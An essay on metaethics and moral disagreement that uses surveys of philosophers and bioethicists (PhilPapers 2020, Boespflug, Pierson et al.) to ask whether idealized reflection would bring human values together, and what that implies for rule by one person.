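# What lasting disagreement among moral philosophers shows about whether human reflection converges

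## The question and the argument in outline

Moral philosophers have written systematically about how people should live and act for more than two thousand years, and universities have paid them to do so for well over a century. They still disagree about the foundations of their subject. Brian Leiter, a philosopher who works on Nietzsche, argues in the National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010) that the most embarrassing fact in the history of moral philosophy is that its practitioners have reached no rational consensus on any substantive foundational claim.

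People dispute what outsiders should learn from the lasting disagreement among moral philosophers. One possible lesson is that reflection doesn't lead everyone to the same values. If long and careful thought about ethics did, the people who do it for a living should show some sign of it. If they show little, then perhaps human beings in general would not end up with the same values however long they thought. In that case it matters a good deal whose reflection decides things, especially in a society with a sole ruler, meaning one person who holds lasting and unchecked control.

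### Reflection and where it leads

Reflection means examining one's moral views in the light of facts, arguments and cases, and revising them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies how advanced AI might shape the long-run future, gives an everyday example. Someone buying a partner a birthday present might suspect that after years of earnest thought about ethics they would spend the money differently, because they could no longer justify ranking the partner's interests above anyone else's. They could change their mind without learning anything new about the partner or the present, by noticing that their habit of favouring the partner conflicts with a principle of equal concern, and giving up the habit. Another person who reflected just as carefully might reject the principle instead.

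A person's *reflective endpoint* is the set of values they would hold after reflecting as long and as well as possible. *Reflective convergence* is the claim that different people's reflective endpoints are the same, or close enough that each person would be content with the other's. Two people count as having converged if their ideal societies differ only in how many concert halls they contain, but not if each would regard the other's ideal society as a terrible waste.

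Philosophers explain "as well as possible" with some account of *idealized reflection*, meaning reflection that follows a stated procedure and is free from ignorance, bias, inconsistency and lack of time. They have proposed several procedures, which need not all lead to the same conclusions.

The best-known account of how reflection works came out of the philosophy of science. Nelson Goodman, writing in the 1950s about the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, held that people justify their rules of inference by checking them against the particular inferences they accept, and justify those inferences by checking them against the rules. John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used the name *reflective equilibrium* for the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia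 of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a process that begins with considered judgements, which a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain or lose. In the narrow version, the person finds principles to match those judgements and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. The person may have to give up any judgement along the way, so someone could start out a conventional liberal and finish as a follower of Marx or Nietzsche.

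Most moral philosophers work in roughly this way, whether or not they use the name. But the method does not guarantee a single result. Rawls conceded that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, since the principles a person reaches can depend on their initial judgements and on the course their reflection happens to take. He then set the matter aside, but it is the main issue for anyone who wants to know whether human beings would converge.

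### What philosophers disagree about

*Normative ethics* is the study of what makes acts right or outcomes good. Its three main families of theory differ in ways shown by Transplant, a well-worn case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). A surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them all. Suppose killing the healthy patient would have no relevant effects beyond his death and the survival of the five. May the surgeon kill him?

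*Consequentialism* is the view that a choice should be judged by the states of affairs it brings about. In its most familiar form, utilitarianism, what matters is welfare. Five lives hold more welfare than one, so the surgeon seemingly must operate. Many consequentialists dislike this verdict and amend the theory to avoid it, for instance by assessing general rules instead of single acts. *Deontology* is the view that choices should be judged by whether they conform to moral norms. On its familiar versions, some choices are forbidden however good their results. The surgeon may not kill an innocent person for his organs, even to prevent several other surgeons from doing the same.

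*Virtue ethics* treats character traits such as honesty and benevolence as basic and explains right action in terms of them. Compassion for the five might, on its own, move the surgeon to operate. Virtue ethicists know that a single good impulse can lead people to act wrongly, so they add practical wisdom, the capacity to see which features of a situation matter most. A surgeon who had it would presumably refuse, because she would see that operating would betray someone in her care.

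In other cases, moral philosophers agree about what to do but disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of somebody who plainly needs help. The utilitarian helps because helping maximizes well-being, the deontologist because a rule such as "Do unto others as you would be done by" requires it, and the virtue ethicist because helping is charitable.

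*Metaethics* is the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. According to Sayre-McCord's *Moral Realism*, realists start from the view that "Nigel ought to keep his promise" purports to report a fact, just as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and that some such moral claims are true. *Moral realism*, in the stronger sense that matters for convergence, adds that they are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. *Moral anti-realism* denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes two broad forms of the denial. Some anti-realists hold that moral properties do not exist at all, either because moral judgements do not describe anything (noncognitivism) or because they are attempts at description that fail (error theory). Others hold that moral properties exist but depend on minds.

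Neither moral realism nor anti-realism settles whether reflection would lead people to the same moral views. People can come to believe a moral truth without being moved by it, or avoid learning it because they suspect that acting on it would require sacrifices. And even if there are no independent moral facts, creatures with similar minds might end up with similar values. Forethought suggests that readers who find the idea of moral realism confused should think about predictions instead. Would beings from very different starting points, including aliens and AIs, come to the same ethical views in the right conditions? Or would only beings who started close together, as humans might have done? We can ask these questions without first deciding what moral claims mean.

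### Agreement about what?

People who disagree about whether humans share the same values are often talking about different things. Convergence might mean agreement on what to do in familiar cases, on moral theory, or on what the best possible future would look like.

Moral philosophers already agree a lot about familiar cases. Ralph Wedgwood, in a reply that the National Humanities Center published below Leiter's essay, points out that they all think people should normally keep promises, help those in need, and refrain from lying, killing and torture. He adds that the concrete cases that divide them by theory are nearly all odd ones involving runaway trolleys. That seems to understate the disagreement, since philosophers also argue over eating meat and capital punishment. Still, he is right about the familiar cases, and anyone who reads only about clashing theories will miss that agreement.

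Forethought argues that agreement of this kind gives little evidence about the best possible future, since people agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks well-being consists in pleasure, and a preference theorist, who thinks it consists in people getting what they want, both favour good health, though neither values it for its own sake. But if they had the technology to redesign human life, the hedonist's ideal life might drift towards undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, and the preference theorist might find that life worse than an ordinary one. If each listed improvements to the world in order of priority, the lists might match for a long way down before they diverged. After that point, pursuing a near-best future by the hedonist's standards would rule out a near-best future by the preference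 theorist's.

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes a similar comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of the network but end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but if they were asked to fill the universe with whatever is best, they would choose completely different things.

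Even people who agree on a moral theory might not fully converge. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, convinced that only pleasure and suffering matter, and still disagree about which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. How to rank experiences is an example of a *free parameter*, a choice that a moral view or a procedure of reflection leaves open and that facts and logic do not settle.

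So someone can consistently believe that people agree on familiar cases but would disagree on the best future. Forethought takes this position and defends it with an analogy. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they keep walking for a hundred miles, a slight difference in heading will leave them far apart. The analogy shows that closeness now is poor evidence of closeness later, but not that the walkers will separate, because it gives them no destination. If both were heading for the same town, they would end up together, and people disagree about whether reflection has a shared destination of this kind.

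### What people infer from moral disagreement

Philosophers have drawn quite different conclusions from the fact that people disagree about morality.

Some conclude from this disagreement that there are no moral truths. Leiter, drawing on Nietzsche, notes that philosophers such as Kant, Mill and Aristotle offer apparent justifications for conflicting moral views. He argues that the simplest explanation is that philosophers defend whatever views meet their psychological needs, that these needs vary, and that somebody will accept almost any starting premise. Moral facts play no part in this explanation, so Leiter sees no reason to believe in them.

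A more cautious conclusion is that moral truths may exist but nobody knows the contested ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a version of this argument from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. On her principle, a belief is not knowledge if another person denies it and the believer has no more reason to think that person mistaken than to think themselves mistaken. The principle does not depend on what people would believe under ideal conditions. Disagreement between two equally confused people can prevent both from having knowledge, even though both might do better with more thought.

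The remaining conclusion is that reflection would not lead people to agree. The encyclopedia calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the most favourable circumstances that human inquirers could hope to achieve, and it treats the amount of radical disagreement as an essentially empirical question. Many arguments against moral truth use radical disagreement as a premise, but whether people would converge is a separate question from whether there are moral truths. Someone who denies that there are moral truths can still expect humans to converge because they share a psychology, and a realist can expect permanent disagreement because some people would never see the truth. Someone who thinks that nobody knows the answers today may also hope that a few more centuries of reflection will supply them.

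The case against trusting a sole ruler's reflection needs only the claim that reflection would not make people's moral views converge. It therefore avoids one of Wedgwood's objections to Leiter, that disagreement about foundations is too narrow a basis for concluding that there are no moral truths at all.

### The argument, step by step

1. The people who have reflected most on ethics disagree deeply about it.
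2. Better reflection would not remove most of that disagreement.
3. So human reflective endpoints differ.
4. A sole ruler's reflective endpoint is only one of them.
5. So a ruler's reflection is weak assurance of a good outcome.

Some people reject this conclusion. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable, coming to care about it, and mostly achieving it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey, but AI systems that could do their jobs might let one person rule without them. The same systems could give that person far more help with reflection than any philosopher has had, so whether reflection leads to good values has become a practical question.

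Leiter relies mainly on the historical record to argue that philosophers disagree deeply and that better reflection would not resolve their disagreement. Kantians and utilitarians have refined their positions for over two hundred years, and he sees no lifelong Kantians turning into utilitarians or the reverse. They are trained and have time to think, so he finds it incredible that ignorance, irrationality or partiality explains their failure to agree. But much of his argument depends on that incredulity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several realist replies, including Derek Parfit's suggestion that secular ethics is still young and David Brink's that people have not reflected systematically enough. It also notes that philosophers describe the proper method of reflection so vaguely that it is hard to tell whether anyone has carried it out competently.

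Wedgwood raises a different doubt, about how strongly philosophers believe the theories they defend. A philosopher might give one theory a 40 per cent chance of being true and each of two rivals 30 per cent, and reasonably spend a career arguing for the favourite. A colleague might give 40 per cent to one of the rivals and 30 per cent to each of the other two theories. The two would look like committed opponents in print, yet their degrees of belief in any of the theories would differ by at most ten percentage points. Published disagreement could therefore be greater than disagreement in belief, though by how much is unclear.

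Applying the argument to people in general takes a further step. Philosophers are few and unrepresentative, and a profession that rewards new objections may produce more disagreement than reflection alone would. On the other hand, the philosophers Leiter has in mind often share a culture, training and reading list, which ought to make agreement easier for them than for humanity at large. The step also depends on which kind of agreement is at issue. Philosophers who never agreed on a theory might still end up with views similar enough to be acceptable in practice, unless the best future is so specific that small differences in theory would lose most of its value.

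The argument that a ruler's endpoint is only one among many generously assumes that the ruler would do the reflecting and act on it. The buyer of the birthday present might well suspect what long reflection would recommend and buy the present anyway. Forethought thinks that most people today would likewise not be moved by what their idealized selves concluded. If rulers are like most people in this respect, their reflection offers even less assurance than the argument claims.

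Carlsmith calls robust convergence among humans a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and he doubts that any given person would be safe to put in charge of the whole future. He also thinks that a great many people would do far better with it than an AI whose goals had nothing to do with human ones. "Weak assurance" is a fairly modest conclusion and is compatible with this, because it allows that a ruler may still turn out well. It also holds whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, conflicting endpoints cannot all match them, and seizing power does not make a ruler's endpoint more likely to match. If there are none, the ruler's subjects could reflect without error indefinitely and still have reason to object to the society they got.

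## What surveys of philosophers find on moral theory and metaethics

Leiter's evidence that moral philosophers disagree about foundations comes mostly from their books. Books can't show how many philosophers hold each view, because a field in which nearly everyone agreed could still produce many dissenting books. Surveys of philosophers are needed to learn how widespread the disagreement is.

In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), David Bourget of Western University and David Chalmers of New York University report how 1,785 philosophers answered a survey of 100 questions in the autumn of 2020. They ran the survey online using the records of PhilPapers, a database of philosophical publications. They had also run a survey in 2009, with 931 philosophers and 30 questions, so they could check whether opinion had changed.

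### How the survey worked

The organisers invited 7,685 people. Of these, 6,112 held regular posts in philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States. The rest worked in other countries and had published in English. Each participant was given 40 main questions and at least ten from a further set of 60, many of them more specialised. Participants could then continue through the remaining questions, and just over half answered all 100.

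Respondents could "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it. They could also judge each option separately, write in an alternative, or give a neutral reply such as "agnostic" or "no fact of the matter". The headline percentages combine accepting and leaning, so a philosopher who leans toward deontology counts as much as one who accepts it. Wedgwood suspected that philosophers believe their favourite theories less firmly than their publications suggest, but these percentages can't show whether he is right.

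*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, accurately describes its respondents as English-speaking philosophers from around the world, but 56% of them worked in the United States and 80% placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking universities. The organisers left out questions from non-Western and non-analytic traditions because they struggled to find any that suited multiple choice and that enough respondents would recognise, though they concede they could have done more. So the results cannot show whether Confucian or Buddhist philosophers, say, are any closer to agreement.

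Only 23% of the people invited finished the survey, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Bourget and Chalmers checked this against their database. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (the study of knowledge) had responded at about one and a half times the rate one would expect from their numbers, and women at about three-quarters. The organisers then gave extra weight to the under-represented groups. Support for virtue ethics rose from 36.1% to 38.3%, while deontology and consequentialism each lost about a point or less. Moral realism slipped from 59.8% to 57.7%. (These percentages are a little lower than the ones below because they include people who skipped the question.)

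Reweighting corrects only for traits that the organisers could observe. Philosophers who dislike surveys might also dislike moral theories, for example, and reweighting would not reveal it. But a quarter of respondents endorsed virtue ethics and no other theory, which made it the most popular single answer. Most of the philosophers invited didn't finish the survey, and about 58% of them would have to hold that view for it to have even a bare majority among everyone invited. That is more than twice the rate among those who finished.

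### Three theories and no majority

The survey asked respondents to choose between the three main families of normative ethics, and it reports the answers in two ways.

| Answer | Inclusive | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |

The inclusive figures count everyone who endorses a theory, while the exclusive figures leave out anyone who also endorses another. Someone who accepts both deontology and virtue ethics therefore counts toward the inclusive figure for each theory but toward the exclusive figure for neither. In its exclusive count, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* puts such people under "other", along with those who rejected all three theories or gave a neutral reply. This category comes to 33.8%. About 15% of respondents combined theories. Among the main questions that asked for a choice, only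 those on the aim of philosophy and the nature of gender drew more combined answers.

No theory comes near a majority on either count. If exactly one of the three families were correct, at least 62% of the philosophers who picked a single family would be wrong, and the share would be that low only if the most popular family were the correct one.

Most of these respondents don't work on ethics, and only 358 named normative ethics as a specialisation. Even among those specialists, deontology, the most popular view, falls just short of half. It has 48.7% support, compared with 37.2% among other philosophers, when we count inclusively and leave out "other" answers.

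### What the labels hide

A survey that offers three labels makes philosophers' opinions look simpler than they are. Many philosophers are pluralists, who think that several basic considerations matter, such as promoting welfare, keeping promises and respecting rights, and that no single principle underlies them all. Some respondents expressed this view by combining answers, and another 31 wrote in "pluralism".

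Pluralists don't necessarily all agree with one another, though an optimist might see them as the start of a consensus because they no longer insist that one family of moral theories has the whole truth.

Pluralists still have to decide how much each consideration weighs, and pluralism itself doesn't settle this. Two pluralists might agree that welfare and rights both matter, and that the surgeon in Transplant must not kill one patient to save five, but disagree about whether he may kill one to save five thousand.

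Particularists hold that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another. Only 23 people wrote in "particularism" when asked about normative ethics. But on a separate question about particularism and generalism, the view that morality does rest on principles, 33.7% favoured particularism and 54.6% generalism. Most particularists must therefore have given another answer to the question about normative ethics. Many probably chose virtue ethics, whose supporters were noticeably less likely to be generalists (a correlation of −0.40, on a scale from −1 to 1).

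People who share a label can also disagree about cases. In Footbridge, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a bridge into its path. According to simple consequentialism, one should push him. Of all respondents to the survey, 22.0% would push and 56.0% would not. Accepting consequentialism had a correlation of 0.42 with being willing to push, so the label predicts the verdict, but fairly loosely. Consequentialists who assess general rules instead of single acts have a reason not to push, and consequentialists of every sort disagree about what makes an outcome good.

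So the three-way split overstates some disagreements, because it separates people who would act alike in nearly every situation they will face, and understates others, because it groups people whose ideal worlds might have little in common.

### Metaethics

Philosophers agree more about the status of morality than about its content. Moral realism attracted 62.1% of respondents and anti-realism 26.1%. Cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs and so can be true or false, attracted 69.3%, and noncognitivism 20.7%. Realists have to be cognitivists, but so do error theorists, who reject realism.

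A more detailed question, which 1,024 people answered, offered five accounts of what morality is.

| View | What it holds | Inclusive | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Moral facts are part of the natural world | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | Moral facts exist but are not natural facts | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | Moral truths depend on the standpoint or agreement of people who reason about what to do | 20.8% | 17.7% |
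| Expressivism | Moral claims express attitudes such as approval | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Error theory | Moral claims try to state facts and fail | 5.3% | 3.9% |

The realist majority contains two main groups, which disagree about what sort of thing a moral fact is and so probably also about how anyone could discover one. The two plainly realist answers add up to only 52.3% on the exclusive count, while 61.6% chose realism alone on the simpler question. Different groups of people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap. But some constructivists probably also call themselves realists, because they think that moral claims can be true. The 62.1% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how many philosophers believe in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.

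Moral realism does not settle whether people would converge. Philosophers mostly believe in moral truths, but they split almost evenly over which theory describes them.

Some of the survey's less famous questions bear more directly on reflection, including one about practical reason, or how people reason about what to do. On the Humean view, a person's reasons ultimately depend on what that person wants, so people with different basic desires could reason flawlessly and still reach very different conclusions. On the Kantian view, every rational being is subject to requirements that come from reason itself. Aristotelians connect good practical reasoning with living well as a human being. The Aristotelian view drew 38.7% support, the Humean 30.6% and the Kantian 18.9%. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who expects reflection to converge, since Aristotelians and Kantians both propose a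 standard that does not vary with each person's desires. But the two standards differ, and people might fail to find or follow either one.

Another question was whether moral judgement motivates by itself. Internalists hold that someone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least somewhat moved to do it. Externalists hold that someone could make that judgement without being moved at all. If they are right, a sole ruler could reach the correct moral conclusion and have no motivation to act on it. Internalism drew 41.0% of respondents and externalism 39.3%.

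The survey also asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. 70.2% thought they can, and 19.4% thought they can't. The question was about disagreement in general, not ethics specifically. If the majority view holds for ethics too, moral disagreement could last even if no one has reasoned badly, and removing errors might not be enough to bring people to agreement.

### What makes a life go well

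On the survey's question about well-being, the objective list theory drew 53.2%. It says that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Desire satisfaction drew 18.6%, and hedonism and related views, on which only experiences matter, drew 12.7%. The hedonist and the preference theorist in Forethought's example, who wanted such different futures, therefore both hold minority views.

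Answers to the experience machine thought experiment fit this pattern. The machine would give anyone who plugged in whatever experiences they liked, but they would lose touch with the real world. Asked whether they would enter, 76.9% of survey respondents said no and 13.3% said yes. People can refuse for many reasons, but a convinced hedonist would find most of them hard to justify.

Well-being was one of the 60 additional questions, but respondents who chose to answer more than the required fifty don't seem to have skewed the result. When the organisers looked only at respondents who had the question among their required fifty, support for the objective list fell only from 44.7% to 44.1%, with skipped answers included.

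The label "objective list" is unusually broad, which weakens what looks like the survey's strongest evidence for convergence. It leaves open what belongs on the list and how much each item is worth. One supporter might rank knowledge and achievement highest, and another love and pleasure. They could give the same survey answer and still want very different things for a civilisation able to provide either in enormous quantities.

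### Measuring agreement

Percentages are awkward to compare when one question has two options and another has five. The agreement index makes this easier. It is the chance that two respondents drawn at random give the same answer. If the shares of the answers are p₁, p₂ and so on, the index is

A = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

since the chance that both people give the first answer is p₁ × p₁, and likewise for the others. The index reaches 1 when everyone agrees. It is lowest when the answers split evenly, where it equals one divided by the number of options.

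In normative ethics, 66.2% of respondents favored only one of the three theories. Leaving out "other" and rescaling the three shares to sum to 1 gives 0.298 for deontology, 0.324 for consequentialism and 0.378 for virtue ethics. Their squares are 0.089, 0.105 and 0.143, which sum to 0.34, compared with 0.33 for an even split. The same calculation for other questions gives the following results.

| Question | Options | Index if evenly split | Agreement index |
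|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Practical reason | 3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Well-being | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Nature of morality | 5 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Moral motivation | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Principles or particularism | 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Moral realism or anti-realism | 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Cognitivism or noncognitivism | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Two philosophers who each hold a single moral theory are thus about as likely to share it as if they had chosen at random. The index is higher for realism than for well-being, but its lowest possible value is also higher for realism. Measured from the lowest possible value for each question, agreement is greater on well-being.

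Leaving out "other" overstates agreement in normative ethics, because it drops a third of the respondents. If each of them disagreed with everybody else, the index would fall to 0.15, but that assumption is too pessimistic, since a pluralist who accepts deontology and virtue ethics partly agrees with the supporters of both. The index also treats all differences as equally large, so a naturalist realist counts as disagreeing with a non-naturalist as much as with an error theorist.

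Philosophers are unusually evenly divided on moral theory, even by the standards of their field. On whether there is an external world that we can know about, another question with three options, the index is 0.79, though that may only show that philosophers kept a belief they had before they studied philosophy. Free will is a fairer comparison, since people have argued about it for about as long as they have argued about ethics, and there the index is 0.50.

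### Eleven years later

A single survey can't show whether a disagreement is lasting or slowly closing, but some of the same people answered the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020. PhilPapers compares their answers across the two surveys. It separately compares the faculty of 99 mostly highly ranked departments in 2009 with the faculty of 100 similar departments in 2020. Both comparisons use exclusive figures and count skipped questions as "other".

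| Normative ethics | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Other | 31.8% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 38.0% |
| Agreement index | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Over eleven years, the leading theory lost support among the same people, the least popular theory gained support, and the three ended up closer to an even split. The shift was small. The percentages are consistent with a group of about 340 people, so consequentialism had a net loss of roughly twenty supporters.

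The rise in "other" may mean that philosophers were giving up on single theories as they got older, or it may be due to the 2020 form, which made it easier to endorse several answers at once. "Other" rose by a similar amount in the comparison between departments, which fits the second explanation. To allow for this, Bourget and Chalmers calculate a "swing", which measures how far an answer has moved relative to the average for all the answers to its question. Among the people who answered twice, consequentialism stood 6.7 points above the average of the three theories in 2009 and 2.6 points above it in 2020, a swing of about −4. Virtue ethics had a swing of +4.4. These were among the larger movements in the survey, and most swings among the same people were under 2 points.

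Departments changed less than individuals did, with a swing of only −0.5 for consequentialism and +1.9 for virtue ethics. The two groups don't match exactly, and people who volunteer for the same survey twice may be unusual, but new arrivals could explain some of the difference. If established philosophers move away from consequentialism while their departments hire younger ones who accept it, the overall mix will stay about the same. So a profession can keep the same divisions for a long time even when some of its members change their minds.

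In metaethics, agreement rose slightly on one question and fell on another, while a third remained tied. Among the same people, realism rose from 54.9% in 2009 to 56.4% in 2020 and anti-realism fell from 30.6% to 27.6%, raising the agreement index from 0.54 to 0.56. Cognitivism fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and its index dropped from 0.69 to 0.65. On moral motivation, the two sides were tied at 34.7% each in 2009 and at 32.6% each in 2020. The largest swing on any question was away from the majority view on the original trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five. The share who would divert it fell from 74.8% to 67.4%.

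Bourget and Chalmers take the small swings as support for the common impression that philosophers don't often change their views. But the swings are net figures, so they are weaker evidence for this than they appear. If ten Kantians became utilitarians and ten utilitarians became Kantians, the swing would be zero. Leiter thinks such conversions hardly ever happen, and he may be right, but the published totals can't confirm it. They do show that any conversions did not favour one theory enough to make the group converge.

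Eleven years is also a short time, and these respondents were already trained and established in their careers when it began. Many probably spent the period thinking about language, physics or the history of philosophy, and only occasionally about ethics. The comparison therefore counts against the idea that philosophers will come to agree if they carry on as they are. It is much weaker evidence about what they would conclude after centuries of concentrated thought, with better information and fewer biases.

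## Agreement on practical questions

Philosophers who can't agree on a moral theory may still agree about what people should do. *Concord in Ethics and Bioethics* (2010), a post on a BMJ medical ethics blog, quotes Wedgwood's guess that there is significantly less disagreement among contemporary philosophers on fiercely controversial issues such as homosexuality and the death penalty. The philosopher Mark Boespflug has since run two surveys that largely support this guess, and they are the best evidence that outsiders overestimate how much moral philosophers disagree.

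### Two surveys of ethicists

For the first survey, Boespflug recruited people through Leiter Reports and Daily Nous, two blogs that many philosophers read. He included answers from 364 people with a doctorate or master's degree in philosophy, about nine in ten of whom claimed some area of ethics as a specialisation or competence. Because people who respond to a notice on a blog may be unusual, for the second survey he randomly picked ten American universities that grant doctorates in philosophy and 18 American colleges, and invited their ethicists. Of the 136 he invited, 48 took part. This sample is less self-selected than the first, but it is small and comes from one country.

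Both groups disagreed about moral theory. In the first survey, the three families of theory had almost equal support, and respondents also disagreed about what mainly justifies punishment. In the second, virtue ethics led with 42.5%, but only 10.6% accepted it outright and the other 31.9% leaned toward it. This somewhat supports Wedgwood's other suspicion, that philosophers hold their favourite theories rather loosely, though the evidence comes from about twenty people.

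The same philosophers mostly agreed on practical questions. Among those who took a side in the first survey, 91% thought abortion should generally be legal in the first trimester, and 93% thought it should be legal in cases of rape or incest. Of the specialists in punishment, 85% thought capital punishment should be illegal. In the second survey, 98% thought governments are justified in allowing same-sex marriage. Clear majorities in both surveys thought it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat and to test cosmetics on animals.

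Everyone in the second survey condemned chattel slavery, dangerous child labour, and imprisoning or killing people for their religious beliefs. More than 97% condemned foot binding, female circumcision and torture as a punishment, so at most one person dissented on each. Unanimity among 48 people does not prove unanimity in the profession, although nobody expects many philosophers to support slavery. If 6% of ethicists disagreed, a random sample of 48 would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them.

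Many of Boespflug's headline percentages leave out people who took neither side, which makes agreement look somewhat greater than it is. His respondents split 51 to 49 on whether abortion should be legal in the third trimester, and they were roughly evenly divided on keeping animals in zoos, bringing back extinct species, cutting police funding, and giving preference by race or gender in hiring and university admissions. Only a small minority of the roughly one hundred issues he asked about divided them this closely, but that count depends on which questions he chose to ask. Several of the most lopsided results concern details of American gun law, such as background checks and waiting periods, and each one counts as a separate agreement.

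### Other philosophers and bioethicists

In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers of all specialties several practical questions. The table gives the agreement index for each question, again leaving out "other" answers.

| Question | Answers | Index if evenly split | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible 81.7%, impermissible 13.1% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Experience machine | Refuse 76.9%, enter 13.3% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
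| Original trolley problem | Divert 63.4%, don't divert 13.3% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1%, permissible 17.7% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Footbridge | Don't push 56.0%, push 22.0% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Eating animals | Omnivore 48.0%, vegetarian 26.5%, vegan 18.4% | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Two philosophers chosen at random are far more likely to agree about abortion than about moral theory, where the index was 0.34. The majorities on practical questions held when Bourget and Chalmers corrected for respondents' keenness to take part, gender and specialisation. The share who called abortion permissible stayed at 77.7%, and the share who called capital punishment impermissible rose from 72.4% to 75.4%. These percentages include skipped answers.

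Eating animals is the obvious exception. The PhilPapers question covered eating animals and animal products "in ordinary circumstances", and no answer won a majority. Boespflug asked separately about factory-farmed and humanely raised meat, and found a dominant view only about factory-farmed meat. Some PhilPapers respondents who accepted eating animals may therefore think it permissible in principle but object to most of the meat on sale. If so, the three-way split overstates philosophers' disagreement about existing farms, though it fairly represents their disagreement about what humans owe to animals.

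Bioethicists, who study the ethics of medicine and biology, agree on many of the same issues. In *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson, Gibert, Orszag and colleagues (2024) surveyed Americans who had presented at the field's main conference or belonged to a training programme. The summary *Survey: bioethicists' views on bioethical issues* reports that 824 of the 1,713 people contacted replied. Of those who replied, 87% thought abortion permissible, 59% thought clinicians may help patients end their own lives, and only 15% thought it permissible to pay people for organs such as kidneys.

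In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compare those answers with their own survey of 200 journal authors and editors, a group that probably included more people from outside the United States. Of these respondents, 77.5% agreed that abortion is permissible, 73.5% said the same of voluntary active euthanasia, 85.5% rejected the death penalty, and 95% thought patients should be free to refuse beneficial treatment. Respondents were most divided on transgender issues. On puberty blockers for children with gender dysphoria, 35% were in favour, 33.5% were against, and the rest could not say.

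Räsänen and colleagues' respondents were also less united on female circumcision, which Boespflug's respondents had condemned almost unanimously. Of Räsänen and colleagues' respondents, 86.5% disagreed that it is *sometimes* permissible. The difference may lie in the people surveyed or in the word "sometimes", which invites respondents to look for exceptions. Philosophers are good at finding exceptions, so a survey that asks about the usual case will tend to find more agreement than one that asks about every case.

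### Did reflection produce the agreement?

Boespflug's respondents were about ten times as likely to be liberal as conservative, and about 25 times as likely to be very liberal as very conservative. *At the Table or On the Menu*, published by CMDA, an association of Christian doctors that is unhappy about the imbalance, quotes Pierson and colleagues' finding that 87% of the bioethicists in their sample were liberal, compared with 25% of Americans. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans consider immoral?*, based on surveys in 2025, reports sharp differences between Republicans and Democrats over abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty. Ethicists agree on some of these issues, but perhaps they already agreed before they studied ethics.

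This matters for two reasons, the first of which concerns truth. In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, Smith (2024) applies a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a hundred of them copy the other one, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. And if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will nearly always be wrong.

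Smith thinks philosophers are probably independent enough, because they weigh one another's arguments rather than just copy one another's conclusions. Accuracy is the bigger worry, because people assess evidence unfairly when they already have convictions about a question. Shared political convictions would make this worse, since they would bias everyone in the same direction.

The other reason is that convergence requires that reflection would bring people together from different starting points. If liberals become ethicists and keep the opinions they arrived with, their agreement is weak evidence of where conservatives would end up after reflection.

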